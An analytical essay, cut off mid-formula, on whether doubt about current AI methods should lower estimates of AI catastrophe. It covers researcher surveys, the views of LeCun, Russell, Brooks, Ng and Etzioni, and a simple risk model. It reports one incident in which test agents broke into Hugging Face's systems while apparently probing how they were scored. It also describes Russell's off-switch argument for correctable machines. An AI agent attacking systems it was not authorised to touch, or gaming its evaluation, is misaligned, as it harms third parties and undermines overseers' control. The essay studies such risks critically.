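### How many researchers doubt current methods?

The most commonly quoted figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* highlights that 76 per cent thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. AAAI (2025) ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research, for which it also assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The 475 respondents came from the society's wider community. About two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent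 worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

The panel included Russell as well as Brooks and Etzioni, whom he had answered with the 1933 story, and Norvig contributed to the chapter on AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that current systems struggle with long-term planning and causal reasoning, cannot learn continuously, and lack a human-like memory for particular events.

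The 76 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger views on the subject than the other respondents.

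*Chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, by zohaibahd, describes the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models, and The Decoder's headline narrows it to language models. Doubting that scale will lead to AGI is not quite the same as doubting the current paradigm, because companies also improve current methods through engineering. A respondent who expected today's neural networks to reach AGI after ten years of refinement could still have answered "unlikely" to a question about scale.

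The 76 per cent is the share of respondents who doubt current methods, so it doesn't imply that those methods have a 24 per cent chance of success. Someone who answers "unlikely" might have 5 per cent in mind or 40. If the doubters all gave current methods a 20 per cent chance and everyone else gave them 70, the average would be 32 per cent.

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known sceptic. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and was chief AI scientist at Meta. He left to found AMI Labs, a start-up building "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave so that they can predict what an action will do (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models were very limited and were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

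LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, in remarks that the Korea Herald reported and 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) relayed in Chinese. He said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He concluded that machines handle language easily but struggle with the physical world. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, and said this was because the sequences in those subjects are predictable. LeCun's company and the companies that sell language models have opposing financial stakes in whether he is right.

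Russell's view of language models is close to LeCun's. In December 2025 he told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that they "may have reached pretty much the plateau", because companies had used up all the high-quality text. A month later he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the newer reasoning models, which combine a language model with classical algorithms that search through many possible steps of thought, were closer to AGI. He thought they were probably still not enough and that the field needed new ideas, but he declined to say what those might be.

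### What current methods achieved in 2026

Most of these doubts date from before the autumn of 2026, and the results since then are evidence against them. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in between and reduced the tier from 50 to 43, but these changes could not account for most of the rise.

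ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score was about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

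METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody knows how much further the trend has gone. A system that fails half the time is also far from ready to work alone.

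LeCun could say he expected these results, since mathematics and software have answers a computer can check. This explains FrontierMath and most of METR's tasks well. It explains ARC-AGI-3 less well, because a system has to learn how each environment works by acting in it, although the environments are on a screen and much simpler than a street. The absence of a car that can drive anywhere is evidence for LeCun, but Russell pointed out in the Handelsblatt interview that driverless cars already fill whole streets in San Francisco.

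A reasonable reader of the 2025 survey should now give current methods a better chance than its respondents probably did. How much better is a matter of judgment and depends partly on what counts as a current method. Russell describes reasoning models as language models plus something older. Someone who defined current methods in 2020 as predicting the next word would have to say that at least one missing idea has already arrived.

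### The arithmetic of doubt

Let p be the chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI. If they are not, let q be the chance that somebody finds the missing ideas within the period in question, which the methods of the last section can estimate only roughly. Let d₁ be the chance of catastrophe if AGI comes from current methods, and d₂ the chance if it comes from a breakthrough. Catastrophe here means human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Then

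risk = p × d₁ + (1 − p) × q × d₂

All the numbers in this calculation are only illustrations. If q is 0.3 and d₁ and d₂ are both 0.1, someone who thinks current methods have a 60 per cent chance of sufficing gets a risk of 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 7.2 per cent. Someone who gives them a 20 per cent chance gets 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 4.4 per cent. Cutting p by two thirds therefore cuts the risk by less than two fifths. Even someone certain that current methods will fail is left with a 3 per cent risk, because q × d₂ does not depend on p.

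So doubt about current methods should usually lower an estimate of catastrophe. Russell's argument is compatible with this because it shows only that the estimate should not fall to zero. The formula gives the level at which the estimate stops falling.

Doubt about current methods raises the risk only if q × d₂ is greater than d₁. If q is 0.3 and d₁ is 0.1, d₂ would have to be above one third, making the breakthrough more than three times as dangerous as the existing route. Because d₂ cannot exceed 1, doubt can never raise the risk when d₁ is larger than q. Someone who puts the chance of disaster from current methods at 40 per cent and the chance of a breakthrough at 30 per cent should therefore lower their estimate of the risk on learning that current methods are failing, however dangerous a breakthrough would be.

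| Assumptions | Risk if p = 0.6 | Risk if p = 0.2 | Risk if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, d₁ = d₂ = 0.1 | 7.2% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| A breakthrough is very unlikely: q = 0.05 | 6.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| A breakthrough is very likely: q = 0.8 | 9.2% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| The new design is easier to control: d₂ = 0.02 | 6.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| The new design is twice as dangerous: d₂ = 0.2 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
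| The new design is four times as dangerous: d₂ = 0.4 | 10.8% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Each row after the first changes one number. Doubt lowers the estimated risk a lot when a breakthrough is unlikely or the new design is easy to control, but very little when a breakthrough is likely.

The third row also shows why the period matters. Over ten years q may be small, and doubt about current methods is reassuring. Over a century q may be close to 1, and if the two routes are equally dangerous, doubt affects when a catastrophe might happen but has little effect on its overall probability. Russell told Whitworth that he expects AGI eventually even if today's investment boom collapses. Sceptics who give a low figure because they think language models are a dead end should therefore state the period it covers.

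The formula leaves out the possibility that AI which falls short of AGI could cause a catastrophe. Russell has described how people could use AI as a tool to attack financial markets and communications, or to create a small engineered pandemic. He put the deaths in the thousands or millions, so most of these events would not count as catastrophes in the sense used here, but one of them might lead to something worse. If the chance of catastrophe were 2 per cent when neither route leads to AGI, the first row would rise to 7.8 and 5.5 per cent. Doubt would then lower the risk slightly less, since it makes that outcome more likely.

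The formula also treats p and q as if they were independent. But evidence that current methods are strong, even if they aren't strong enough to reach AGI, is also evidence that they can help researchers look for the missing idea. LeCun's concession about programming and mathematics matters because language models that write good code may shorten the search for whatever replaces them. Someone who doubts that these models will reach AGI therefore has reason to raise q as well as p after the results of 2026.

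### Would a breakthrough be more dangerous than the present route?

The effect of doubt depends heavily on d₂, the danger of a design that does not exist. Nobody can measure that danger, and there are arguments in both directions.

Much of today's safety work relies on features of today's systems. Because language models learn from human writing, developers can influence them with instructions in English, for example by training a model to prefer the answer that sounds most like something Gandhi might say. Russell and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety, called such techniques "extremely brittle". A system that learned mainly by acting in the physical world might have no comparable feature, and developers would then have to start again with less time.

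Heavy spending could shorten that time further. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected American spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in 2026. In 1939 physicists who understood fission still had to wait years for factories that could separate uranium. A company that found the missing idea in AI might be able to run it almost at once in data centres it had built for language models. That would not work for an idea that needed different hardware or long experience in the physical world, as LeCun's might.

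Russell hopes for a lower d₂, because the missing idea might be a safer kind of machine. He has worked on systems that are uncertain about what people want, learn it from how people behave, and accept correction. Such a machine might let people switch it off because doing so gives better results on average. Suppose an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the machine's owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the action and letting the owner stop it is worth 7, because the owner will allow the good cases and block the bad ones. The machine therefore does better by letting the owner switch it off. It loses this reason if it becomes certain of what the owner wants, or if the owner often judges badly.

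But a breakthrough may not be the kind Russell wants. He told Whitworth that the way to a safe superintelligent machine is long, narrow and difficult, and that companies are not following it. A company in a race will presumably use whichever idea works first. In the Handelsblatt interview he said breakthroughs coming soon would be "in a sense even worse" than a collapse of the boom, because the world would then have AGI with no way of controlling it. He hoped the bubble would burst and give researchers a decade to redirect the technology towards safe designs.

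For Russell, then, d₂ depends on when the breakthrough comes. If it comes quickly, d₂ is probably at least as high as d₁, for the reasons about preparation given above. If it comes after a long pause that people have used well, d₂ could be much lower. But if governments and donors took the failure of language models as proof that there had never been a problem, researchers might reach the next breakthrough with less safety work done than now. Doubt about current methods could therefore raise d₂ by changing what people do, although the formula treats the two as separate.

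Doubt about current methods would raise the estimate of catastrophe only if d₂ were much larger than in the table. Doubling d₂ still leaves the sceptic's estimate below the believer's. A fourfold increase reverses the order, but none of the arguments above gives a reason to expect one that large.

### Sceptics who are calm and sceptics who are alarmed

LeCun and Russell agree that language models are not the way to AGI, but they disagree almost completely about the danger. The title of Forlini (2026) gives LeCun's position: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he has said that any figure for the chance of such a catastrophe is a wild guess, but that the catastrophe is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that governments which allow private companies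 to take the risk are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty".

Both men have a low p, so they must disagree about q or d₂. LeCun can hardly have a low q, since he has founded a company to produce the missing idea and says the next breakthrough will come from systems of the kind it is building. His lack of concern therefore has to rest on a low d₂, meaning he believes that machines with a good understanding of the physical world would be safe, or easy to make safe.

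According to Alliancy, LeCun said in his Paris talk that language models were too limited to endanger humanity. He also said that people who warn of extinction did so partly to look ethical, and that they had an enormous superiority complex. His target was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had just called for the industry to slow down. If LeCun is right about language models, he has answered Amodei's fear of systems built with current methods, but not Russell's fear of their successors. He would need a separate argument for that, perhaps that a machine able to predict the results of its actions can be built to plan only within fixed limits.

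Most AI researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would reach AGI. Many of them still wanted caution, but they seemed to worry mainly about harms that present systems already cause. According to van der Weij, 77 per cent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23 per cent preferred. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a smaller group wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control such systems, while most either opposed a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one. When asked for the most pressing ethical problems, 75 per cent of those who answered chose misinformation and 59 per cent chose privacy.

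High estimates tend to come from people with more faith in current methods. Axios lists Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20. Hinton has said that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the men may have heard one another's figures.

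### Has Russell given a probability of his own?

Russell has often repeated these estimates, and readers could easily take them for his own. He does not appear to have given a probability of extinction.

The clearest evidence is a sworn statement Russell gave in December 2025 as an expert witness for Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. A lawyer asked him twice whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell called it the right question, then said the number ought to be closer to 1 in 100 million a year, which people would accept and which is comparable to the background risk from asteroids. He mentioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 per cent, but said he did not know where it came from, beyond being Acemoglu's best guess. He said a reliable number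 was very difficult to give, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. In April 2026 the judge ruled that he could not discuss extinction before the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

Russell did imply a figure in one remark to Whitworth. He said that an acceptable chance of extinction would be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". Multiplying 1 in 100 million by 100,000 gives 1 in 1,000, as does multiplying 1 in a billion by a million. If he meant these as yearly rates, the total over a century would be about 10 per cent, the lower end of the range the company heads give. He was probably converting their estimates roughly in his head, so the remark is poor evidence of what he believes.

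In the Handelsblatt interview, he said his gut feeling was a 25 per cent chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the AI bubble burst, and a 75 per cent chance that it would burst because companies could not deliver what they had promised investors. The 25 per cent figure is an estimate of q over a few years from someone who thinks p is low. It is high compared with Davidson's 8 per cent for AGI by 2036, an estimate that leaves out what today's systems can do.

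In the same interview Russell cited estimates of 10, 20, 25 and sometimes 50 per cent for human extinction, which he attributed to the companies. He described these as the chances of extinction if the companies reach their goal, so they are estimates of d₁ or d₂, not of the whole risk. Multiplying them by his own 25 per cent gives between 2.5 and 12.5 per cent for a catastrophe resulting from breakthroughs in the next few years. Russell has not done this multiplication in public, and he may have little confidence in the result, since he told the lawyer that he could not say where such estimates come from.

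The company heads are an odd source for him to rely on. They know their systems well, but he otherwise distrusts their judgment, and some of them expect current methods to succeed. He uses their figures mainly to make the moral point that the people taking the risk admit how large they think it is, and that point holds whether or not the figures are accurate.

### How far his case now rests on visible progress

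Russell used to stress how much AI lacked. In an undated interview reported in Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world*, he thought superintelligence was at least half a dozen significant steps away, though they might happen "overnight". He still spoke of many gaps when he told the Carnegie Council (2020) that people have a whole range of intellectual tools that nobody knew how to give to machines. His case for concern then needed something like the Rutherford story, because the AI systems of the time were plainly not dangerous in the way he feared.

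By 2026 he was arguing mostly from what companies had built and what their leaders had told him. In a podcast interview that summer, which Gardels describes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he said that reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits". This is compatible with what he had told Whitworth about a plateau. He had been talking about learning from text, and companies have since made much of their progress by rewarding models for answers that a computer can verify. A model that can write down intermediate results and keep working has no fixed ceiling on what it could compute, but training may not teach it to do everything a person can.

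Still, the prediction now looks wrong if Russell meant that progress itself was about to stall. Within a year of that interview, systems went from almost no success on ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it.

Gardels writes that, in Russell's view, AI has now crossed the threshold at which a system achieves its aims whether or not people want it to. Russell is more careful in the passage Gardels quotes. He describes a loss-of-control transition that has not yet happened, and an earlier one, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time researchers need to learn how to keep control. Again reporting other people's opinion, he says most of his contacts think the earlier transition has already happened. The action claim rests on the same comparison, but counts the time left from the first sign of a breakthrough rather than from today. If his contacts are right, starting work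 now would not be enough unless companies also slowed down.

Gardels's main example is an event from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it had set them to attack something, but nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. Existing systems therefore pursued a goal in a way their makers did not intend, which is the failure Russell described in 2014 and direct evidence about d₁.

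This part of the case doesn't depend on the Rutherford story, and it would be just as strong if breakthroughs always gave 20 years' notice. A paradigm sceptic may reply that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were dangerous only because a company gave them hacking tools and failed to contain them. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Russell's older argument still matters to a reader who accepts that conclusion and doubts that current methods will get much further, because almost all of the risk that reader still sees comes from q × d₂.

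## Is any such breakthrough in sight, and would we see it coming?

One reply to people who still worry about q × d₂ is that nobody is close to the missing idea. Several well-known AI researchers have said this since 2014. People often fail to distinguish the reply's two claims, that no breakthrough is near and that we would notice if one were.

### The critics of early concern

Rodney Brooks built humanoid robots at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published the same month as the Edge discussion, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing a real advance with a much larger one. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had taught computers to label a picture of a cat but had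 not given them intentions or any grasp of what a cat is. A malevolent machine would need both, he argued, as well as a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them.

Brooks compared this with flight. Engineers had been building winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird. Faster computers helped, but somebody first had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. He thought each item on his list would take harder innovations than that, and thousands of scientists and engineers working for, "most likely, centuries". In an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), he likened fear of runaway AI to seeing car engines become more efficient and concluding that warp drives are just around the corner.

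This is a claim that many separate ideas are missing, which would make AGI much less likely even if ideas arrive often. But the 2014 essay also calls the time scale "a completely open question" and cites Armstrong and Sotala's collection of failed predictions to show that everyone is guessing. If so, the estimate of "centuries" is also a guess. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter agreed with most of it but would not dismiss "some kind of left-field breakthrough" within 25 years.

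Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team, made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. He allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, but said he didn't know how to work on that productively so far ahead. Russell's asteroid example answers the objection that the danger is far off. Russell adds in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. A closer analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a good reply to the joke, but it doesn't show Ng what useful work he could do.

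LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make a turbojet safe. In a May 2024 post on X, he moved the date to 1925 and imagined somebody demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Both versions are about making a machine safe before anyone has a design for it, though people sometimes retell them as a remark about regulating jet airliners.

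The 1930 version of LeCun's comparison is weakened by its date, because the British engineer Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January of that year. The rest of the history supports LeCun's point. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939 and the first jet airliner entered service in 1952, so engineers had over 20 years between Whittle's patent and the first airline passengers. They also learned from accidents, including two airliners that broke up in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue. The comparison therefore reassures only people who expect AI's failures to be survivable. Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni had described the risk as one of unpredictable and potentially irreversible results.

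A 2016 survey asked Fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. Of these, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", 7.5 per cent chose an earlier date and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so took the answers to mean that the Fellows saw no threat.

Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that Etzioni had not asked experts about a threat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was attacking, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers that question. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

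In a brief reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the discussion should rest on data, and left the remaining disagreements for time to settle. His survey can't settle them until 2041, when its 25-year horizon ends. It was also too coarse to show whether the Fellows thought a breakthrough was possible sooner, since someone who saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years".

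### A target that physicists could name

The critics also object to the 1933 story itself. By then physicists knew how much energy a nuclear reaction releases, and they had just discovered the neutron. Szilard could say in one sentence what he still lacked, an element that emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, and he could estimate what the search for it would cost.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, notes that the Los Alamos physicists trusted their calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood". AI researchers have no comparable laws of intelligence, so they can't make a similar calculation. Lanier said in 2014 that it was absurd to predict an arrival from one's acceleration without knowing "the basic geography" of the journey.

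*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a 2026 Live Science opinion piece, lists abilities that today's AI systems lack: consistent reasoning, long-term planning, factual consistency and reliable performance outside the training data. But the list describes how these systems fail, and an engineer can't learn from it what to build or how to recognise the right idea on paper. Szilard, by contrast, was looking for an element that emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, so he knew what to measure in each element.

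Defenders answer that the human brain shows the goal is attainable. This is at least as good as any evidence of possibility that physicists had in 1933, since brains do think and nobody had then seen a nuclear chain reaction. Brooks has questioned part of the inference, because brains may not be computers. This doubt matters less than it seems, since a machine might match a person at most intellectual work without working as a brain does, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping.

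We can't infer from the brain when a breakthrough in AI will come. The sun shows that fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, yet engineers still haven't built a fusion power station. So the critics are right that the gap in AI could be much wider than the one Szilard faced, but it could also be narrower, because nobody has measured it.

The disanalogy gives less support to the critics' other claim, that we would see a breakthrough coming. In 1933 the target was very clear, and the best experimenters in the field still produced fission for four years without recognising it. A vaguer target should make a breakthrough harder both to find and to foresee. Critics can therefore fairly cite the vagueness of the goal as a reason to think AGI is far off, but not as a reason to think we would have warning.

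### Etzioni's canaries

In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (MIT Technology Review, February 2020), Etzioni proposed warning signs he called "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Each was an ability that, once AI had it, would show that human-level AI might be approaching. He ruled out victories at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work by framing the problem. He also ruled out the full Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, because passing it would mean that human-level AI had already arrived.

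He proposed four canaries, and their condition in 2026 is mixed.

**Framing its own learning problems.** Etzioni observed that people choose what a machine should learn, collect the examples and decide what counts as success. Within months, GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks from a written description and a few examples, so people no longer had to frame a separate learning problem for each. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, went further and found a way to cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. But its users still had to choose the problem and supply a program that scored each attempt. A central dispute now is whether AI systems can do that part too. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, dismisses AI companies' claim that their models will program far better successors as an old futurist trope.

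**Driving as well as a person.** Waymo carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in five major American cities in 2025 and plans to do so in ten by the end of 2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes the people who support the service. Customer agents take reports of trouble, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions but sent so many requests for human confirmation that some blocked the streets while they waited, according to a Waymo explanation quoted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Self-driving cars have moved closer to Etzioni's standard of human-level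 driving but have not met it.

Etzioni wanted an AI doctor that could interview patients, weigh complications and cope with the unexpected. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Google's AMIE system and 20 primary care doctors held text consultations with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Specialists who compared the two rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Most doctors aren't used to consulting by text, however, and the actors didn't have real illnesses. AMIE also did no physical examinations, so the study tested only the interview part of a doctor's job.

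**Holding a real conversation.** In 2020 Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy would not fit in his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer. This warning sign has since appeared. Even the Live Science piece, which predicts that AI will end in disappointment, says that machines now converse and argue "with uncanny fluency". In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a human character. They picked the AI as the human 73 per cent of the time. According to Etzioni, passing the full Turing test should have meant that human-level AI had arrived. Hardly anyone drew that conclusion from the experiment, and a five-minute chat is an easier test than the one he had in mind.

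Etzioni promised that when a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on red lines. His argument against early concern depends on this promise, but he gives no evidence for it in the essay. The collapses so far can't test it, because AGI has not arrived, but they do show that a collapse need not persuade anyone. ChatGPT brought fluent conversation to the public in November 2022, yet in 2023 Ng told a US Senate forum that extinction warnings were science fiction, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Once a machine can do something, people tend to decide that it was never a sign of general intelligence. Sometimes they are right, which makes such signs hard to use.

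### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of reaction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, only one student in ten did. Yudkowsky thought people held back because they were afraid of looking foolish. He argued that people learn little about the fire from a fire alarm, but that it lets everyone know at once that leaving is acceptable.

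He argued that AGI will have no such alarm. There will be warning signs, but each will be open to dispute, so no single event will make it respectable to act. He also argued that experts' sense of how far away AGI is would not help. Researchers judge a problem's difficulty by how hard it feels with their current tools, but different tools will solve it. The problem can therefore feel decades away until shortly before someone solves it.

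Yudkowsky had tried this at a conference, where he asked a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences like the one about the trophy, where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to. The panellist expected no system to reach 80 or 90 per cent on them in that time. The panellist was right about those two years but had almost no view of what would follow. In 2019, a few months after the two years were up, researchers at Etzioni's own institute reported 90 per cent.

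Katja Grace disagreed with much of this in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She pointed out that real alarms are a poor model for what Yudkowsky wanted, since people often sit through them. People also leave dangerous places without alarms all the time, perhaps because they see more smoke or follow the first person brave enough to stand up. She did not think embarrassment was the only explanation of the smoke experiment, because people also treat their neighbours' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. She argued that concern about AI can build up from many pieces of partial evidence, and that people who want others to act should look for ways to make acting easier instead of lamenting the missing alarm.

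The events of 2026 partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, most commentators accepted the facts but drew opposite lessons from them. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that people were now very close to being outsmarted. Ng told an audience in New Delhi that "these are engineering problems to be solved", as NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports. Yudkowsky expected people to disagree in this way about warning signs. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace that September without a consensus to support them, as Grace thought people could.

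Brooks had offered a different reason to expect warning in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He argued that superintelligent machines would not surprise anyone, because people would already have lived with less capable and less hostile ones. Annoying machines would come first, then grumpy ones, and only later any that wanted to be rid of us. This is sensible if abilities improve in small steps, and the record of large jumps in technology suggests that they usually do. However, the annoying machines would help as a warning only if people treated them as one.

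### Where the critics stand in 2026

Newport, a computer scientist and author, holds the old position. He wrote in September 2026 that "We have no idea how to create such machines", that they might not be possible, and that if they are, "many, many key technical innovations" would have to come first. He gave no probability or date. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimated that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, according to CBS News. Both are opinions about ideas or developments nobody has seen yet.

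Ng still dismisses the warnings, but no longer mainly because he thinks AGI is distant. In September 2026 he called them "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He now says that companies stoke fear to attract investors and to win regulation that would hurt free competing models. He also compares AI to aeroplanes, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The motives he describes may be real, but Russell, who sells no models, doesn't have them. The aeroplane comparison is an argument that the machines will be controllable, which he would need even if AGI were close, so he has in effect moved from a low q to a low d₂.

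LeCun also thinks something is in sight. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that something better would replace the current language-model approach in three to five years.

Brooks has moved furthest, although he is still a sceptic. In 2014 he wrote of centuries. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), he says that current techniques may run out of steam, but "When? We do not know." He compares them with steam power, which transformed the world for two centuries but was no use for aeroplanes. He thinks researchers should already be working on successors, because new technologies take decades to become practical. His remaining predictions are dated and public, which is rare among both critics and believers. He expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

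Brooks's case now depends on how slowly technology develops. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and often longer. Neural networks took about 60 years to go from the early model neurons to large language models. When a reader suggested that these cycles might be shortening, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

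This is the critics' best argument, but the count of years depends on where it starts. The first reactor came only four years after the discovery of fission. Brooks allows that a war can speed things up. He might also say that fission was one step in a longer programme that began with radioactivity in the 1890s. That would be fair, but then a long programme could reach its last step at any time, and an observer couldn't tell from its age how many steps remained.

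Brooks's record contains the closest parallel in AI to the physicists who missed fission. In 2015 he mentioned that researchers were adding a "focus of attention" to deep learning, and wrote that nobody had any idea how hard it would be or whether the approach would reach a dead end. In June 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, by a team mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, a new kind of network based on a form of attention. Today's language models are built on it. On 1 January 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would win general acceptance no earlier than 2023, and that the key paper already existed. He was right on both counts, but he admits he had "no idea it would be LLMs".

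So an expert who was looking for the next breakthrough, and knew it was probably already in print, couldn't identify it. About five and a half years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT, roughly a year less than between the discovery of fission and the bomb. Specialists in language processing took up the transformer well before ChatGPT, but few of them foresaw how far it would go.

### What "in sight" would have to mean

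Observing no sign of a breakthrough is evidence that none is near, and how much it counts depends on how often a near breakthrough would show a sign. Suppose that p is the chance, before anyone looks, that the missing idea will arrive within ten years. Let u be the chance that an idea so close would show no sign that people recognise. If nobody ever sees false signs, then after a careful look that finds nothing the chance falls to

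pu ÷ (pu + 1 − p)

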